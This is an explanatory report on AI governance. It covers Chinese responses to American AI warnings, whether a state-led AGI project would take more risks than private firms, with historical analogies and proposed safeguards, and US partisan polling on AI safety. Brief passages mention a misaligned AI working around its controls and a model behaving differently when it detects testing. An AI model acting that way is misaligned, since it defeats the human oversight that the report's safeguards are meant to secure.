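China's internet regulator had already warned in 2024 that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control, and it expanded the warning in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese companies kept trying to catch up throughout that time. China's leaders seem to resemble the players in the second table, who fear a disaster but will not stop while their rival continues.

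Other Chinese reactions give more support to the worry that warnings make governments race. On 13 September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in all areas. In the same article he described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He used the news of a dangerous American model to argue both for caution and for competing harder.

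Some Chinese listeners take American warnings about AI as a pretext rather than as evidence that AI is powerful or dangerous. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses American companies of using talk of risk to keep out competitors, and politicians of using it to justify chip controls. ChinaTalk found a similar suspicion among Chinese AI workers, some of whom have begun to think American developers are driven by hostility to China. Anthropic's leaders have encouraged this suspicion by warning about AI and about China's government together. An American advocate who uses fear of China to win votes in Congress for a safety law may also make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

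## Would a state-led AI project have weaker reasons to be careful?

Some advocates of restraint fear that a state-led project, in which a government owns, directs or closely controls the development of advanced AI, would take greater risks than a company because it would face weaker consequences for a disaster. A company that causes one can lose customers and investors and be held liable in court, whereas a government agency usually keeps its budget, and the people it harms often cannot sue it. Others think a government could be more cautious, because it could end the domestic competition that makes companies hurry.

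### From contracts to a national laboratory

A government can control a company without owning it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the example of American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The government typically holds no shares in these firms, but it is their main customer, decides which staff may see secrets, places its own inspectors in their factories, and can make them put its orders first. People often call similar government control of AI companies "soft nationalisation".

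The Trump administration has already gone some way in this direction. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few weeks later, The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's model off the market may find it hard to refuse. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, shareholdings, public contracts and control over chips rather than with a seizure,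 and on that definition it has begun in several countries.

Trump and Bernie Sanders both support public shareholdings in AI companies. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes talks in 2026 between officials and AI companies, including OpenAI, about voluntarily giving the government shares. Trump said he would look into the idea, and his administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a stake of 5%. Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand over 50% through a one-time tax paid in shares. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) explains that a public fund would hold the shares, vote with them and take seats on the companies' boards.

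Abdul El-Sayed, the Michigan Senate candidate, proposed that the public elect or appoint a majority of each frontier developer's board, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the companies outright. Most of these plans are at least as much about sharing wealth as about safety. A public majority on the board could greatly change how a company treats risk, but a non-voting 5% stake would have little effect.

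A single national laboratory would be the most centralised form of state-led project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, named after the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The president might be able to start such a project without buying a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies. The government could take most of the advanced chips, leaving too few for anyone else to train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

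Kalash thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize their AI companies. Free-market groups oppose even milder forms of government control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

### Who pays for an accident

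One reason to worry that a state-led project would be less careful is that people can sue the American government only where Congress has allowed it. Since 1946 Congress has allowed most claims for negligence, but not claims that arise abroad or claims about judgements that the law leaves to officials. In 1947 a ship carrying fertiliser from a government programme exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims could not recover damages, because officials had used their discretion in deciding how to make and ship the fertiliser. A decision to train a powerful model despite a known risk would probably count as discretionary too. Contractors can sometimes share this protection when they build to government specifications, so soft nationalisation might also make private developers less careful.

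But a private company's liability is also limited. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and no one could sue after human extinction. Government immunity therefore matters most for disasters that a company could survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid. Congress can also remove that immunity, as it did in 1992 when it let states fine federal sites that broke hazardous waste laws.

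Companies also answer to customers and insurers. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) notes that a firm caught breaking environmental rules can lose market share and shareholder value, and that these losses sometimes exceed the fine. An insurer can charge a reckless firm more or refuse to cover it. A government laboratory that sells nothing has no customers to lose, and governments mostly cover their own losses instead of buying insurance.

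This discipline depends on what customers can see. A business will notice if a chatbot leaks its data, but it cannot tell whether the developer nearly lost control of an unreleased model. Insurers are also reluctant to cover catastrophes they cannot price. They would not fully insure the first American nuclear power stations, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money for larger claims. Voters can punish a government for a disaster much as customers punish a company. A president might fear losing an election more than an executive fears a fine, but only if voters learn what happened.

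### Who checks the project

Konisky and Teodoro explain why governments are bad at policing themselves. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm for polluting, but could hardly do the same to the US Navy. Agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost a court case over a dam that threatened a protected fish, it persuaded Congress to exempt the dam. An AI laboratory with the president's support could seek exemptions in the same way.

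Part-ownership creates a similar conflict. Kalash warns that a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once might protect an AI company from safety rules or competition. To prevent this, Kalash proposes a separate public fund with limited voting rights and no influence over regulators.

Governments can reduce the conflict by separating the people who build something from the people who inspect it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to oversee civilian reactors. But the weapons plants kept regulating themselves, which suggests that separation is hardest where national security is involved. Private AI companies have the problem too, since even Illinois lets them choose their own auditors.

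**Secrecy** would make outside checks harder still. Bostrom writes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. The project's scientists had little influence on how the government used the bomb. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, four physicists advised the committee that considered its use, but their advice was not binding, and many of their colleagues objected to it in petitions and reports. An employee of a secret AI project who took a safety concern to a journalist might be committing a crime. The law that protects contractors who report wrongdoing covers "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely the danger is or when it will arise.

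AI companies are secretive too, and most of the employees who described unsafe models to reporters in November 2026 did so anonymously. Some secrecy also improves safety by protecting powerful models from theft. But a company employee can resign and warn the public, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, while a government official with the same fears may have to keep quiet for life.

The main safety advantage Bostrom claims for private development under public rules is **a second veto**. A dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the state, whereas in a national project the state's consent is enough. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI, people and governments around the world may buy shares, and the host government sets safety rules but promises not to seize the companies.

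A second veto over AI training runs helps most when the two parties want different things. Suppose a company and a government would each wrongly approve a dangerous training run 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 9% of the time. But if fear of China drives both decisions, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure could stay close to 30%.

Bostrom's own account shows how that independence could weaken. Ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials who work inside the company. Such close ties would make it harder for either to check the other. A government veto also works only if the company has to ask permission, and most American law does not yet require it to. Some of the protections Bostrom proposes for investors, such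 as placing data centres and model weights in several countries, could also make it harder for a worried government to step in.

The model also has an advantage for people outside the host country. Bostrom notes that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, although an accident could harm all of them. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections and could rarely sue, so the US government would have little direct reason to count their losses. Foreign shareholders would at least have votes in the company. But most people own few or no shares, and Bostrom accepts that poorer countries would have very little influence per person.

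### A project built to win

A government might start an AI project because it fears that China will build advanced AI first, and the project's managers would then see delay as failure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in its first bomb test. Several of its scientists later believed that the project had lacked caution largely because estimates of German and Soviet progress were inaccurate. Intelligence about a rival AI project could easily be wrong in the same way, and officials who want a bigger budget would have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress.

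A military AI project can have its own reasons to be careful, and commercial developers also face deadlines and rivals. Commanders want weapons that obey orders, and nuclear powers have built elaborate controls against accidental or unauthorised use. But those controls guard against enemies, faulty equipment and disobedient people, whereas a misaligned AI system might actively work around its controls. An armed force with long experience of guarding nuclear weapons could underestimate that risk.

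### The case for centralising

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. The clearest benefit is less racing among Western companies. A single project could also adopt one set of danger thresholds without the fear of careless competitors that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between several companies. Competition can also improve safety when developers examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Merging the projects would end these benefits of competition along with its harms.

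The effect on the race with China is much less certain. A single project could pool the West's computing power, move faster and build a longer lead, which could allow it to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise its own development in response, and a large bureaucracy might be slow and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

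Security is another argument for government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Forethought replies that a single project would also be a more tempting target, and that a very large one might have as many people and buildings to protect as several small ones. The government could instead impose strict security standards on private companies or help them meet those standards.

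A national project could also give someone clear authority to halt training. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let the president order an immediate stop to any training run. No statute now plainly grants the president this power over private developers. But the proposed FRONTIER Act would grant much of it without nationalising anything, so the need for this authority supports legislation as much as public ownership.

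Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competing project, fewer independent experts could notice if someone secretly trained a model to serve a small group, and the group might use it to seize control of the government. Forethought says this judgement could easily be wrong. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, or who doubts that regulators could ever slow several companies at once, might reasonably prefer one project.

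### A simple model of care

A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a developer chooses how much safety effort, *s*, to make, and the chance of an accident is *p*₀e^(−*s*), where *p*₀ is the risk with no effort at all. An accident causes a loss *L*, of which the developer bears a share λ. Each unit of effort costs *k*, which includes the ground the developer loses to rivals while it works on safety. The developer's total expected cost is

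λ*L* × *p*₀e^(−*s*) + *ks*.

The developer keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves. At that point λ*L* × *p*₀e^(−*s*) = *k*, so the remaining risk is

*k* ÷ (λ*L*).

This holds as long as the answer is below *p*₀. Otherwise the developer makes no effort to reduce the risk. With *L* = 1,000 and *p*₀ = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Developer | Share of loss, λ | Cost of effort, *k* | Effort, *s* | Remaining risk |
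|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with strong rivals | 0.5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1% |
| State project under the same pressure | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7 | 5% |
| State project with little competition | 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1% |
| State project that provokes a faster foreign race | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 8% |

The state project in the second row is five times as dangerous as the company because it bears a fifth as much of the loss. If ending the domestic race also means the project gives up only a fifth as much by being careful, the two effects cancel. A state project is safer than a company only if *k* falls by a larger factor than λ.

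Secrecy, immunity from lawsuits and the absence of customers all reduce λ. Ending competition between American companies reduces *k*, but a Chinese response would raise it again. Forethought expects the race between the US and China to intensify if the West centralises AI development, and doubts that *k* would fall much. Someone who thinks domestic rivalry causes most of the haste would expect *k* to fall a lot.

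The size of the disaster also matters, because a company bears a much larger share of a $1 billion loss than of a $10 trillion one. If λ is already 0.1 for the company, because the damage would be ten times what it owns, moving the work to a government would reduce care only slightly, and any fall in *k* would make the project safer. The argument that a government has weaker incentives to be careful is therefore less powerful for the extreme disasters that advocates of restraint fear most than for large but survivable ones.

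Decision-makers' beliefs can matter more than either λ or *k*. A leader who thinks the possible loss is a tenth of its true size will make the same choice as one who bears a tenth of it. A national project gives a few officials' beliefs more weight, so its safety could change sharply after an election. The model also assumes that effort reduces risk smoothly. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, extra safety work may achieve little, and willingness to stop development matters more than any of these numbers.

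### Water companies, power plants and hospitals

The best statistical evidence on whether public or private organisations are more careful comes from pollution law. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private organisations that did the same work under the same American rules. They studied about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as the facility's size or water source, its earlier violations, its state and the wealth of its area.

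| Outcome | Public organisations compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent, air violations | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking water health standards | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely, but not statistically significant |

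These are relative differences. In a typical year about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the clean air rules, so public ownership raised the chance of a violation by only about one percentage point. The failures to test and report are probably the most relevant to AI. A utility can breach a health standard because its river is dirty, but skipped tests are usually the managers' fault. Skipping safety tests at an AI laboratory would be a similar failure.

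The results fit the theory that governments are lenient with one another, but they are an imperfect guide to how a state-led AI project would behave. Nearly all the public utilities and power plants belonged to towns, counties or states, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. Managers of a town's water supply often have to ask unwilling politicians for money, a problem that a national AI project with an enormous budget might not have. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

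The private firms in the study also faced inspectors, fines and detailed standards. American AI developers still face mostly disclosure rules, so they may be less careful than private water companies. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky saying that privatisation could help but is "not the only solution". Stronger incentives and practical help could also improve public agencies' compliance.

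### Weapons plants, an anthrax leak and submarines

Nuclear weapons plants resemble a national AI project more closely, because they combined secrecy, a military purpose and self-regulation. Government agencies are among the largest producers of hazardous and radioactive waste, according to a summary of Konisky and Teodoro's work published by the London School of Economics. The Hanford site in Washington State, which made plutonium from 1944, left about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 underground tanks, and more than a third of the tanks have leaked or probably leaked. In 1949 its operators released radioactive iodine into the air as an experiment, and the public did not find out until 1986.

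Outsiders eventually forced changes. FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado in 1989, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Department of Energy estimates that the remaining cleanup of its nuclear sites will cost more than $500 billion. Officials under pressure to produce weapons had left most of that cost to their successors.

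The same pressures could arise in an AI project, but managers might find the harm harder to ignore. Contamination spread slowly and mostly affected people near the plants, so managers could ignore it for a whole career. Loss of control over AI might affect the people in charge within months, which gives them a stronger personal reason to prevent it. Private chemical companies also dumped dangerous waste in those decades, so Hanford does not show how much public ownership added to the problem.

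The worst case of secrecy was in the Soviet Union, where anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before the next shift. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

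The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so its officials could not admit the leak without admitting the programme. An American project would face a freer press, independent courts and an opposition party, which make such a long cover-up less likely. The leak is therefore more informative about a project in a closed state such as China. It also shows that a routine mistake can defeat expensive precautions. Because the government denied the accident, other laboratories could not learn from it.

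The US Navy's reactor programme is the best counterexample. The Navy has run nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and reports no reactor accident that significantly harmed people or the environment. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss. The programme was secret and began during an arms race.

Several features help to explain the record. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme for more than 30 years and insisted on cautious designs and thorough training. His successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to have to deal with the results of their decisions. A single office is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal, and civilian experts review new designs. Crews also sleep near the reactor, so they would suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes.

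The Soviet navy pursued the same mission with much worse results. A reactor failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 killed ten people. The contrast between the two navies suggests that how a government runs a dangerous project can matter more than whether a government runs it. Forethought similarly expects the difference between good and bad versions of a single AI project to be larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

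An AI project could copy Rickover's long tenure and single line of responsibility, but his engineering would be much harder to copy. Physicists understood how a reactor worked, and the Navy could improve a few cautious designs over decades. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models, each generation has new abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A few months' delay to one submarine also probably mattered less to the Navy than the same delay would seem to matter to a government racing for superintelligence.

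### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The safeguards draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Weakness it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report at fixed intervals, after set increases in computing power and whenever listed abilities appear; a panel resolves anonymous objections | Secrecy |
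| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer halts need more senior approval | Pressure to win |
| Civilian board | Technical experts with legal powers must approve each major step | Loss of the second veto |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the rules; another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | A government policing itself |
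| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for emergencies | Exaggerated fear of rivals |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty | The cost of slowing down alone |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up the work | Haste that outruns human supervision |

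The pause rules borrow from Toyota's factories, where any worker who sees a problem can stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, so managers would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour. The dissent panel is modeled on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which staff members' technical objections go to reviewers ideally outside the objector's chain of command.

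The board matters most, because it could restore some of the protection that Bostrom wants from a second veto. Before the project trained a model, refined it, used it internally or gave it wider access to computers, the technical team would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board would have much more power than the existing one for nuclear weapons plants, which Congress set up in 1988. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but need not follow them.

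A board inside the government would still be less independent than a separate company. In June 2025, for example, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president who could replace the AI project's board in the same way would hold both vetoes. Fixed terms and seats for both parties would help only if the president respected them or the courts enforced them.

None of the seven safeguards would make the government pay for the harm it caused or make up for its lack of customers and insurers. Congress could partly fix this by waiving the government's immunity for AI accidents and setting up a fund to compensate victims, including those abroad. In the model above, these steps would raise λ, and a treaty that inspectors could verify would lower *k*.

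The safeguards would also slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers cannot yet produce a complete safety argument for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. A government that had created the project to beat China would be strongly tempted to change the rules at that point.

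## Has AI safety become a partisan issue?

By December 2026, AI safety divided members of Congress largely along party lines. It divided voters much less. Most Democrats and most Republicans wanted stronger rules, though Democrats wanted them more. Recorded votes showed the least division, partly because Congress had not held a floor vote on any bill to restrain frontier AI.

### How an issue becomes partisan

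An issue usually becomes partisan in four steps. First, a prominent leader takes a side. Second, the leader's supporters, most of whom have no time to study the subject, adopt the same view because they trust the leader. Third, people who dislike the leader become suspicious of that view and adopt the opposite one. Fourth, interest groups and donors back the party that suits them, and a politician who departs from the party's position risks losing donations and a primary election.

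A partisan cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which side to take. *Party over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, showed how strong these cues can be. Cohen described either a generous or a harsh welfare scheme to American students and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even the harsh scheme if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed even the generous one if they thought Republicans did.

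Party cues should matter at least as much on a new subject such as AI as on older ones, because people have fewer settled opinions about it. But cues can only influence people who hear them, and AI still ranks low among most voters' concerns.

### What voters in each party want

Almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been more worried since 2021, but their concern fell nine points after 2023 while Democrats' concern kept rising.

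Some safety rules are equally popular in both parties. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found no party difference on compulsory tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found a small gap on a new federal agency for AI in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) also reports a small gap when voters had to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation.

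Other questions divide the parties more. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports responses on whether the government has done too little. In October 2026, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely Georgia voters whether the government should do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The same month, a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) asked about the pace of AI development.

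| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech.co, June 2026 | Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Tech.co, June 2026 | Do not build AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put public protection before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
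| Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | Create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Government should do more | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

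The partisan gap tends to be small when a question is only about AI and larger when it is also about the current government. A Republican who wants safety tests may still hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little. The question about pace did not mention the government, but by October Trump had spent several weeks opposing a slowdown, so calling AI development "too fast" may have sounded like criticism of the president.

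This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the polls differ in their samples and wording. An advocacy group's questions may also be unusually easy to agree with. But even in the polls with the widest partisan gaps, about half of Republicans or more favor caution, which is unusual for a partisan issue.

Democrats and Republicans agree less when a poll question mentions other countries. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were clearly more reluctant. But the Maryland surveys found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts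 supported a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Some Republicans may dislike international coordination in general but accept a particular treaty, and advocates of a joint pause with China would need their support.

### The change after the 2024 election

In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) reports asking 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how strongly they support further AI development. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Republican support moved above Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and has remained higher since.

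Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. Two other surveys fit this idea:

- In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).
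- Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. Since then Republicans' opinion has improved and Democrats' has become much worse, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

Democrats may instead have been reacting to the companies themselves, whose executives became visibly close to Trump. If Jones is right, though, Democrats' support for AI should recover once a Democrat is president, whatever the companies do. The new Democratic Congress is a weaker test, because Trump still runs the agencies.

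Jones's survey polls only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, all of them paid members of an online panel who do not perfectly represent the country. Its question is also about developing AI rather than regulating it, and many people want both.

### Two studies that found no effect

Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between the parties in support for strict regulation, but party had no significant effect once they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Republicans are mostly conservative and Democrats mostly liberal, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people normally mean by a party difference. The two parties' supporters can therefore still disagree about regulation, even if party adds little to predicting a person's view once their ideology is known.

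Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who considered AI risky were more supportive of regulation, but whether they placed themselves on the left or the right made no significant difference. Ideology also did not affect whether they preferred safety to innovation.

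That finding is compatible with a party gap in the United States. Americans made up only 14% of the sample, so a difference that existed only there would almost disappear in the combined results. If left-wing Americans scored 0.7 points above centrists on the survey's seven-point scale, and ideology made no difference elsewhere, the combined difference would be about 0.1. Ideology also differs from party. Trump and Josh Hawley are both on the right but have given their supporters quite different cues about AI.

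Americans divide more sharply by party over AI regulation when a question names politicians, which shows how much the division could grow. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports an early 2026 survey that asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but nearly three times as wide as the gap on whether the government had done too little.

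The public doesn't yet see either party as clearly better at handling the issue, though. In the October poll about the pace of AI, around four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped.

### What politicians think

Politicians disagreed about regulation before most voters had an opinion on it. In surveys of local American officials in 2022 and 2023, Republicans and Democrats differed more over whether the government should regulate AI than over what AI would do. Republican support for regulation rose between the two surveys and reached or came close to a majority, so the gap seemed to be narrowing after ChatGPT appeared.

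*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. About two-thirds thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

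Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight. They were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving the government more staff and expertise in AI. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, including around 43 Democrats, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference over government capacity is large enough to take seriously, and it matters for any law that depends on a new regulator.

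The division in Congress is now much clearer. The journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills for *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (NOTUS, June 2026). Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party held the view typical of the other.

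These figures probably exaggerate the division over safety. Mathur classified attitudes to AI as a whole, so a Democrat worried about electricity prices could count as critical, and a Republican who wanted both more data centres and compulsory safety tests could count as positive. More than half of Congress had said too little to classify. The labels also depended on judgement. After Mathur asked members to check theirs, a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many because their staff objected that the first label was too simple.

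Their objections also show that Democrats were less comfortable being seen as the anti-AI party than Republicans were being seen as the pro-AI party. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI.

### Votes and sponsors

The two best-known AI votes in Congress were almost unanimous, but neither is a good test of support for restraint. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1, but a senator could oppose it to defend states' rights. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, by 409 to 2, and very few politicians want to defend that practice.

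State legislatures offer more variety. Jacobson and colleagues examined the debates and votes behind five early state measures.

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software used in bail decisions to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, when AI reviewed a video interview | Support from both parties |
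| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that relied on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republican support |

They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents objected, its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the bill passed unanimously.

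The two Colorado laws are the more surprising pair, because the stricter one won more Republican votes. The 2021 insurance law required only testing and reporting, while the 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition systems. In 2021, insurers and business groups argued against civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the restrictions and only two industry witnesses opposed them. The 2021 debate also centred on racial discrimination, on which the parties already had fixed positions.

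All five measures passed before ChatGPT appeared, and none dealt with catastrophic risk, so they are a limited guide to the politics of frontier AI. They suggest, though, that losing control of AI could be a fairly safe subject for cooperation, because neither party has a long-standing position on it. A proposal for a licensing agency is more likely to start a familiar argument about the size of government.

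*Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, a broader study of state voting, compared individual legislators' votes on AI bills that protect consumers with their votes on AI bills that promote economic development. Jacobson and colleagues cite this research as evidence that legislators divide by party on consumer protection and that their own party and ideology have a growing influence. One party's control of a state government did not explain whether the state passed AI laws.

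In 2025, Democrats introduced 173 state AI bills, Republicans introduced 84, and the two parties introduced only three together, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) found much more cooperation on the AI laws that states enacted, with sponsors from both parties on 32% of them in 2025 and 31% in the first half of 2026.

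The counts differ mainly because most bills fail, and those that pass are more likely to have support from both parties. Babwah Brennen also counted every sponsor. Among primary sponsors alone, the share of laws with sponsors from both parties fell to 11% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. A typical bipartisan AI law therefore has a main sponsor from one party and a few supporters from the other.

Cooperation between the parties also depends on a bill's subject. In the first half of 2026, eight states fully controlled by Republicans and six fully controlled by Democrats passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. PYMNTS reports that bills against sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent often drew support from both parties in 2025, while bills on other subjects divided them.

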